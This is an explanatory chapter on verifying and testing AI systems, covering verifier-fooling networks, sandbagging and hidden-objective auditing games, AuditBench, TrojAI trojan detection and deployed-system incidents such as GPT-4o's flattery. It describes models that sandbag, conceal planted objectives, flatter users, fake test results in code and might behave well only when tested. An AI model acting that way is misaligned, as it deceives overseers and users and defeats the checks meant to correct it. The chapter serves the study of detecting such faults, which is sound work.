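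In the sentence benchmark, a large model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers. The proof covers a limited region of possible numbers, so it doesn't apply to a reworded sentence whose numbers fall outside that region. A counterexample inside the region may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

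### The proved network and the running one

Most proofs concern an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. A computer rounds each number to a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common double-precision format, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, but 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the format rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53. The order can vary with the hardware and, on machines that do many additions at once, from one run to the next.

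Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact result, and practically sound if they always contain whatever the deployed network calculates. A verifier that adds in the first order above would correctly report exactly 1, but a deployed network that adds in the other order would produce 0. Calculating more precisely during the proof wouldn't help, because the difference arises in the running network.

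Rounding errors are normally far too small to matter in an honestly built network with a comfortable margin, such as the 0.5 in the small proof. But Szász and colleagues show that someone can exploit them to deceive a verifier. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment, for example by swapping the two labels. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A company that buys a network with a proof therefore needs to check whether the proof covers the machines the network will run on. Even if it does, a hardware error could change an answer.

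One alternative is fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within a known limit, so a proof can allow for it. The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026 the organisers have checked each counterexample on a fixed version of the software and given it full weight only if it breaks the property exactly.

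### What no test of behaviour can rule out

Mathematics can also show what tests cannot establish. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) examines whether an evaluator who sees only a system's replies can show that the system lacks an ability. He describes the evaluator and the system by the inputs each can tell apart. For each, inputs that look the same form a group, and the groups form a partition of all inputs.

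In his example, the inputs are twenty worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the final answer and so can't distinguish the two solutions in each pair. The system under test also reads the reasoning, but it can reply to every solution with the valid one that has the same final answer. A system that can't read the reasoning could give identical replies, so the evaluator can't tell the two systems apart. The test can show that the system distinguishes the ten answers, but it can't rule out that the system makes finer distinctions.

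In general, a system that draws all the evaluator's distinctions and more can behave exactly like one that draws only the evaluator's. The evaluator can therefore show that a system draws at least certain distinctions, but not that it draws no others.

Tests can expose a system that draws too few distinctions. If it misreads every 8 as a 3, it gives the same reply to both and must be wrong about one of them. If its replies are random and it gives a suitable reply for 3 with probability p, it gives one for 8 with probability at most 1 − p. Its chance of passing both is therefore at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds a quarter. After m attempts at each, its chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 4^m. The invoice network can't distinguish 12'500 from 500, so a tester who tries both amounts is certain to see a failure.

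A second evaluator who reads the reasoning would help only in part. A cooperative system could then show that it reads the reasoning too, but a system that kept giving its old replies would fail on every flawed solution, just as a system without that ability would. Mahran proves that an evaluator cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker system from behaviour, however many distinctions the evaluator draws.

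The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each reply depends only on the current input, so the system carries no memory from one question to the next. A random seed counts as part of the input.
- Two inputs are either distinguishable or not, whereas real perception is a matter of degree.
- The system knows how the evaluator perceives the inputs, or how the weaker system would reply. It must also be able to work out the necessary replies and be disposed to give them.
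- The evaluator sees only behaviour and does not alter the system.

The third assumption is the most demanding. The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, not that a real model could find them, and an imperfect imitation may be detectable. The lower bound also has a practical limit, because guaranteeing it for all inputs requires testing every one. It concerns whether a program distinguishes inputs, not whether it is skilled, so a program that merely copies its input can distinguish every input without being competent at anything.

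Evaluators had long accepted that tests give only lower bounds on ability. The usual explanation was that testers had not tried hard enough to bring an ability out. In a single-author preprint, Mahran argues that harder questions also cannot help against an exact imitation. His argument supports the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, who objected that Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done badly on purpose. In Mahran's view, a safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated. White-box inspection can provide a different kind of evidence, but it has the same limit if the tool can't distinguish two internal states.

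### Whether to demand a proof

Proof is most worth demanding where failures have severe consequences and testing would take too long. Sifakis puts the tolerable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around one in 100 million hours, which he thinks AI components cannot currently achieve. He argues that people trust traditional systems because engineers can prove properties of them. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certifying neural networks for safety-critical uses. Collins Aerospace, which contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, expects aviation authorities to approve new machine-learning products only after high-assurance verification. A proof also holds when people search for inputs that make the system fail, provided those inputs lie in the set the proof covers.

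Szász and colleagues maintain that no leading verifier they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network. Kaulen, who works on verification, warns that better training for robustness has limited practical value if nobody can complete the proofs with a reasonable amount of computing. On one of his networks, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each picture and ran out of time on 14 per cent of them.

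Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can state the property that matters. For some controllers this is possible. The competition included 12 small networks with two to six inputs each, and tools had to prove a safety condition over the whole range of permitted states. The best tools proved it for six networks and refuted it for the other six. Even these proofs rely on a description of how the machine moves. In one drone benchmark, that description is another small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof of stability applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

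For pictures and ordinary language, a more modest use of proof is to verify a small part of the system. The designers of the sentence benchmark suggest using verified networks as filters to screen what reaches a larger, unverified model. The invoice company could move the payment rule from its network into a short program, which an engineer could prove correct for every amount. That would remove the fault at €10,000, but the program would still pay the supplier in Zürich without a signature, because the network would give it €500 as the amount.

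## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

When nobody can prove a system correct, developers have to rely on tests. A clean result means little unless they know how often the test finds a fault when there is one. Experimenters can measure this by planting faults and running the test.

### Mutation testing

In 1971 Richard Lipton, then a student, proposed mutation testing, a way to measure how well the tests for ordinary software find mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the program's existing tests on all of these copies, called mutants. The larger the share of mutants that fail at least one test, the better the tests are at finding mistakes of that kind.

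Suppose the invoice company moves its payment rule into a short program. The main line holds an invoice if "amount >= 10000" and otherwise pays it, with all amounts in whole euros. The company has three tests, for €500, €8,000 and €12,500. A tool might make these six changes:

| Change | Amounts that now get the wrong answer | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| ">=" becomes "<" | All | Yes |
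| "10000" becomes "1000" | 1,000 to 9,999 | Yes, at €8,000 |
| "hold" becomes "pay" | 10,000 and above | Yes, at €12,500 |
| ">=" becomes ">" | Exactly 10,000 | No |
| "10000" becomes "9999" | Exactly 9,999 | No |
| ">= 10000" becomes "> 9999" | None | No |

The tests catch three of the six mutants. One of the mutants they miss changes ">=" to ">", which reproduces the invoice network's fault at exactly €10,000, so the company learns that its tests would miss that fault. Adding tests for €9,999 and €10,000 would catch two more mutants. No test can catch the last one, because for whole numbers "at least 10,000" and "more than 9,999" are the same rule. Programmers leave such equivalent mutants out of the score, which makes it three out of five before the new tests and five out of five afterwards. In a large program, finding the equivalent mutants can take a lot of work.

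The method assumes that programmers' real mistakes are mostly small, and that tests which catch small mistakes also catch larger ones. Nobody can apply it line by line to a neural network, because no line of the network's code contains the payment rule. Experimenters usually train the fault into the network instead. The invoice company could train a copy on an archive in which every dollar amount is a tenth of the correct figure, and see whether the routine diagnostics reveal the fault.

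### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that one network in ten has a certain kind of fault. A test flags 80 per cent of the faulty networks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 networks, 100 are faulty, and the test misses 20 of them. It passes 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 20 of the 875 networks that pass are faulty, which means a network that passes still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being faulty.

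If the test flags only 20 per cent of the faulty networks, it misses 80, and the chance of a fault after a clean result is 80 out of 935, or 8.6 per cent. The test has then lowered the developer's suspicion only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. In general, if p is the share of networks with the fault, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

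With p at 10 per cent and f at 5 per cent:

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags faulty and sound networks equally often, so its result doesn't indicate whether a network is faulty. Many experiments on AI systems include only systems with known faults, so they can measure a test's detection rate but not its false alarm rate, which requires systems known to be sound.

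### Games between human teams

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published an auditing game, in which teams search a model for a planted fault without being told what it is. They had given the model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in whatever scores its answers, and had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The game also introduced a technique that later auditors adopted, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. When writing as the user, the model may reveal what it was trained to withhold as an assistant.

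With only four teams, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other faults. The game also included no fault-free models, so it could not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, with decoys, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to do worse on a test than they can. The other three were sound, though two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbagging models. They had the models' weights, their test results and a weaker model that they knew was sound.

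| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| What the team could do | Question the models, read their answers, inspect their activations | Also train the models further |
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase the team cleared only one model, Cedar, as fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. The team correctly flagged the other sandbagging model, Oak, but partly for the wrong reason. It rightly suspected that Oak was holding back on computer-security tasks, putting the chance at 75 per cent, but it also put the chance at 92 per cent for a set of reasoning questions on which Oak was not holding back.

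Further training gave better evidence. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests after the team trained it on one correct answer to a test question, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security tasks and withdrew its correct suspicion of Oak. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have restored Oak's full performance too. However, the same training sometimes raised the scores of sound models, so a higher score does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove hidden underperformance, even when they can't tell whether a model has any. They give no general detection rate because they studied only one team and ten models, including five from a practice game.

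### An automated auditor and 56 models

Human auditors can't be tested twice on the same planted fault, because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models for an AI agent to investigate. Each is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing references about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to reveal their behaviour when asked.

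The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model until it has written a fixed amount of text and then names ten behaviours that the model might have. An attempt succeeds if another language model judges that one of the ten is right. The auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Type of access | Success rate |
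|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User messages for the model to complete, prompted by a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Openings of replies for the model to finish, written by a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

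The three best tools depend on a helper model that writes many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. In two thirds of the attempts in which the auditor could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. The records of test conversations distracted it. In attempts where it read summaries of them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas taken from the records.

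Some behaviours appear only under a condition that an auditor has no particular reason to try, like the apostrophe in the Zürich invoice. One model with a planted fault gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. When it had the model write user messages, some of them claimed to come from Anthropic staff, so the auditor compared how the model treated staff of different companies. With this method, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

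The success rates can't be used directly in Bayes' rule because AuditBench has no sound models, and an auditor that must name ten behaviours would name ten for a sound model too.

A later study, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), did include a check for false alarms. Prasanna, Tay and Westover trained a copy of the original Llama model on the answers each of 14 AuditBench models gave to everyday requests. The copies picked up the planted behaviour but were more likely to disclose it. An AI auditor saw three answers to probing questions and was free to conclude that nothing was wrong. It identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78 per cent of cases for the copies and 38 per cent for the AuditBench models.

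Prasanna and colleagues also copied a model with no planted behaviour to test whether copying produces false confessions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5 per cent of the copy's answers amounted to confessions. For the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, the figure was 16.5 per cent, compared with 97 and 100 per cent for copies of models that had these behaviours. The gains were much smaller for some other AuditBench models, so these figures do not apply to the whole collection.

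Some apparent misses may also occur because there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B, before testing a new detection method on them. Only seven passed by showing their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts chosen to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. The other six resemble equivalent mutants, since a test that finds nothing in them may be right. (Sheshadri and colleagues did confirm that all 56 of their larger models show the planted behaviour more than the unmodified model does.) The new method worked on all seven models that passed, but with so few models it could still miss up to 35 per cent of such faults, at 95 per cent confidence.

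### White-box inspection compared with questioning

Questioning can find a fault only if some question exposes it, whereas white-box inspection might find one that has never affected an output. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of inspection.

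AuditBench compared five white-box tools with black-box ones. Two of the white-box tools steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations, and show the auditor how the reply changes. The other three turn activations into something the auditor can read. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into components that researchers can label with a topic. A logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in sentences.

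On the models that were easiest to audit, these white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent. On the harder models, the white-box tools made no difference or lowered the rate by about four points. Their value also varied by behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the auditor succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, but in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Two black-box tools, in which a helper model writes either raw text or the openings of replies, each succeeded 15 times.

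Part of the problem was that the auditor could not interpret the tools' output. One model with a planted fault faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found a component for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

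These comparisons cover the tools available at the time, and better ones soon followed. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an improved way of steering towards honesty found 83 to 91 per cent of the planted behaviours in two groups of AuditBench models. The original honesty tool had found 35 to 39 per cent, and an auditor without steering had found 42 to 44 per cent. The new tool did about as well as the best black-box tool in AuditBench, which had reached 82.6 and 86.6 per cent on the same two groups. Both groups contained only models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour, which are easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

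In the sandbagging game, the team used linear probes, simple formulas that turn activations into a score for deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, and relying on them would have improved the first-phase verdicts somewhat. But they also raised false alarms over harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

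### The search for planted triggers

The largest set of experiments on planted faults came from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. TrojAI began in 2020 to look for trojans, which are faults an attacker hides in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a patch in a photograph, and then does what the attacker intended. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen, some with a trojan and some without.

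*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that has the effect of a trigger. It takes far more computing and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

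The programme measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows the best results for trigger inversion in five of the rounds. The last two columns convert these results into the terms of the earlier calculation, with 5 per cent false alarms and a 10 per cent prior chance of a fault. The conversion assumes that the scores of clean and faulty models follow bell curves of equal width.

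| Models tested | AUC | Implied detection rate | Implied chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020 | 0.91 | 60% | 4.5% |
| Sentiment classifiers for text, 2021 | 0.95 | 75% | 2.8% |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 80% | 2.3% |
| Network security models, 2024 | 0.71 | 19% | 8.6% |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | Near 100% | Near 0% |

The perfect score on language models covers only trojans in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply more than 95 per cent of the time. Four detectors that had scored perfectly gave widely varying results when the organisers ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In a similar experiment on question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05, so the weakness is not universal. Reese and colleagues still call today's large language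 models an unsolved security challenge, and the programme did not evaluate the largest ones.

Detectors also tended to fit the details of one round too closely, and methods that worked on images often failed on text. Even when a trojan was found, the programme's methods weakened it but could not guarantee that they had removed it completely.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these detection rates are for planted faults, but users of a system need to know about natural ones. If a test finds 80 per cent of planted faults but only 20 per cent of natural ones, a developer who relies on the planted rate will believe that a clean result leaves a 2.3 per cent chance of a fault, when the chance is really 8.6 per cent.

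Researchers have reasons to think a planted fault could be either easier or harder to find than one that arose naturally. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning might leave written evidence, though it might also adapt to resist the tester's methods.

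The way researchers plant a fault affects how easily tests find it. AuditBench has the same 14 behaviours in every group of models, yet the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. If the prior chance of a fault is 10 per cent and the assumed false alarm rate is 5 per cent, a clean result would leave a 5.4 per cent chance of a fault at the higher success rate and 8.3 per cent at the lower. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of white-box tools depended strongly on the training method, even after controlling for how often models showed their planted behaviour. In most of its models, questioning almost never identified that behaviour.

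Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models from two published collections. In one pair, both models showed the planted behaviour about 71 per cent of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens recovered the planted behaviour better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models). Experiments on damaged models could therefore underestimate how well the logit lens would work on undamaged ones. The 19 models were small, with about a billion weights each, and Wang and colleagues did not compare planted faults with natural ones.

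TrojAI accidentally came closer to such a comparison. Clean models had sometimes learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these as they could a planted trigger. Detectors flagged some of these models, and the programme counted these as false alarms. But a network that relies on grass to recognise a cow has a fault, as does an invoice network that pays anything with the landlord's logo on it. So at least some methods designed to find planted faults can also find natural ones, and some of the false alarms may have been real faults.

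A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognise when it is being tested, might behave well only during tests. There is almost no evidence about this kind of fault. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing model with a planted fault reliably evades audits this way, so nobody can yet measure how often an audit would catch such a model.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying each test on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which future systems will resemble. A cautious developer could then use the lowest detection rate in the calculation. The choice of faults still depends on what people think of. For example, an engineer at the invoice company who thought of planting a fault with apostrophes would already have reason to check the real network for it.

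Natural faults that have been discovered can supplement the planted ones. If the company ever finds out why it underpaid the supplier in Zürich, it can keep the faulty version of the network and run every new set of diagnostics on it. However, faults that have already been discovered are probably easier to find than the ones that remain.

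## Deployed systems that passed their checks and were faulty

Researchers who plant faults can't be sure that natural faults look the same. Faults found in deployed systems are natural by definition, and some developers have published dated accounts of them. Readers can learn from these accounts which checks a faulty system passed and how long the fault lasted before someone found it.

### An update that flattered its users

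On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing a new model. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the employees who talk to each model before launch said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention flattery. No check before release measured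 flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the employees' doubts.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

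The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the ratings makes the model flatter more, and the flattery then improves its ratings in the test. The invoice company had the same problem when its clerks' pre-tax amounts were in both the training data and the answer key.

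OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a launch. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the measurements look good and the concern rests on testers' impressions. It is hard to judge how much this last promise will help, because OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy before most launches, their doubts about this launch were weak evidence.

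### Faults in the software around a model

A model can also give bad answers when nothing is wrong with its weights, because other software delivers its inputs and turns its calculations into text. Two Anthropic reports, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), describe six such problems. The first three affected Claude models in general, and the other three mainly affected Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

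| Problem | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Foreign characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| The likeliest next word disappeared from the choices | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 10–18 |
| The model reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
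| The software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction made the model write too briefly | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. The software tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

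A workaround hid the third fault for months. Once a language model has assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, other software picks one of the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers saw that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed another fault in the compiler, which affected a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only in certain configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Repairs can also introduce new faults, as Littlewood and Strigini had warned.

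Anthropic's changes had gone through benchmarks, safety evaluations, engineers' spot checks and release to a small group before the 2025 faults reached everyone. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation until late in the month. Anthropic attributes the delay to noisy evaluations, the fact that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules that limited which conversations engineers could read.

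The noise alone could have hidden the first fault. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, about eight answers are affected, and even if all eight became wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

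The deleted reasoning is the clearest case among the 2026 problems of a fault that passed its checks. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it went on clearing reasoning at every later step, so the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The staff were partly using different versions, and an unrelated change to the display hid the fault in most sessions. When Anthropic later gave the change and the related code to its models for review, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

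The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Reducing the default amount of reasoning was a different sort of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had shown that it would make the model slightly less capable. The company accepted this in return for faster answers, but users disagreed with the choice.

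Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version, and it runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised slower releases for changes that might make the model less capable. Some customers remained suspicious, and Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and accusations that the company had pretended nothing was wrong.

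In October 2025 OpenAI investigated reports that its programming tool, Codex, had become worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, concluded that there was no single large cause. His team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and removed it. They also found a fault, affecting fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

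OpenAI's investigation may have missed a fault that Fitch, a Codex user, describes in his own account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Fitch claims that the fault was released on 1 October 2025 and remained until he reported it the following January. He says it changed the settings available to programs that Codex started, produced no obvious error message and appeared only in the released version. If he is right, the fault lasted about 100 days, including the week when OpenAI's engineers were investigating.

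### Processors that calculate wrongly

Hardware can be at fault too. In 2021 engineers at Meta described a processor that gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53. A program used such results to calculate file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost them. Google's engineers reported the same year that they were finding a few faulty processor cores like this per several thousand machines.

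Engineers call this silent data corruption because the machine gives no sign that anything is wrong. Error-correcting codes, the standard protection, detect whether a number has changed in storage or in transit between components, but not whether it was calculated correctly. If a processor multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the codes only protect the 13 from later changes.

AI training is vulnerable because it uses many machines for months. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Meta's figure of about one affected machine in 1,000. A training run on 16,000 processors, with eight in each machine, uses 2,000 machines. At Meta's rate, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent.

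Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of such errors. The company tests each machine after installation and whenever a customer returns it. The tests include a small training run whose results must match stored correct values. Some machines passed at first and began to fail only after use in training. Their early passes may have been right at the time, but the company can't test a machine while a customer is using it.

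The researchers ran the same training on each faulty machine and a healthy one. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference from those results was an error. The worst machine got nearly 3 per cent of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation, while others got fewer than one in a billion wrong. Errors often came in bursts with long error-free periods between them. Three machines made no errors in this experiment, but all three made errors in a second experiment with a deeper network. A faulty machine can therefore pass a realistic test and fail on slightly different work.

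The usual measure of training progress did not reliably reveal the errors. Ma and colleagues found that it stayed similar on faulty and healthy machines during initial training, although the resulting weights drifted apart. When they trained existing models further, some faulty machines produced sudden jumps in the measure, and in some cases the errors completely ruined the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that some large errors fade as training continues while others do lasting damage, so the largest immediate disturbance is not necessarily the most harmful.

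Developers can report only the errors they notice. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent data corruption interrupted Llama 3's training six times in 54 days, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the failures Meta had to resolve when it began training on newer hardware, AMD's MI350X processors.

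Errors can also occur when a finished model answers questions. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which a chip running an image classifier was exposed to a proton beam. In one series of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the collection contained no birds. The program kept running at its usual speed, the memory test had passed and no error message appeared. Few chips in use receive that much radiation, but an operator relying on these indicators would miss any fault with the same effect.

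Engineers can rarely train on faulty hardware and have little control over its errors, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains, so most other experiments simulate hardware errors. Ma and colleagues warn that simulated errors may differ from real ones. Faults planted in models have the same limitation.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

A medical system can work where its developer tested it and do much worse elsewhere. Hundreds of hospitals used a model developed by Epic, a US maker of patient-record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on AUC, the measure TrojAI used for its detectors.

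In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of stays, and only about one alarm in eight was right. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis.

The model used antibiotic orders as a clue, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the warning may come too late to help. A second Michigan study, published in 2024, used records from before Epic revised the model. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspected infection, the model did about as well as guessing. Epic's revised version, released in 2022, relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommends that hospitals train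 it on their own patients' data before use.

Systems often perform worse at a new hospital. In 2022 Alice Yu and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reviewed 86 systems for diagnosing disease from medical images, all of which researchers had also tested on data from elsewhere. About 81 per cent did worse on the outside data, and 24 per cent did worse by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Underspecification may explain part of this, since test results at one hospital don't determine how a network will behave on another hospital's equipment. A hospital can check for such a drop by running the system on records of its past patients before anyone acts on the alarms. Patients are unlikely to report the fault, because someone whose sepsis the system missed doesn't know that an alarm should have sounded.

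### Why incident records give no failure rate

Each of these cases proves that a fault can get through a particular set of checks, but not how often this happens. Suppose one developer makes 100 releases, of which 20 are faulty, and users notice ten of the faults. Another makes 1,000 releases, of which ten are faulty, and users notice all ten. Both would publish ten incident reports. Calculating a rate requires a count of the releases that went well, just as the bounds from clean tests require a count of the tests.

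The dates are also misleading. Anthropic's six problems lasted between 4 and 34 days, but such a table omits faults that nobody has found yet, however old they are. Published faults also tend to be conspicuous ones, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The developer usually writes the account, and outsiders can't confirm everything in it, such as Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of high demand, which may well be true.

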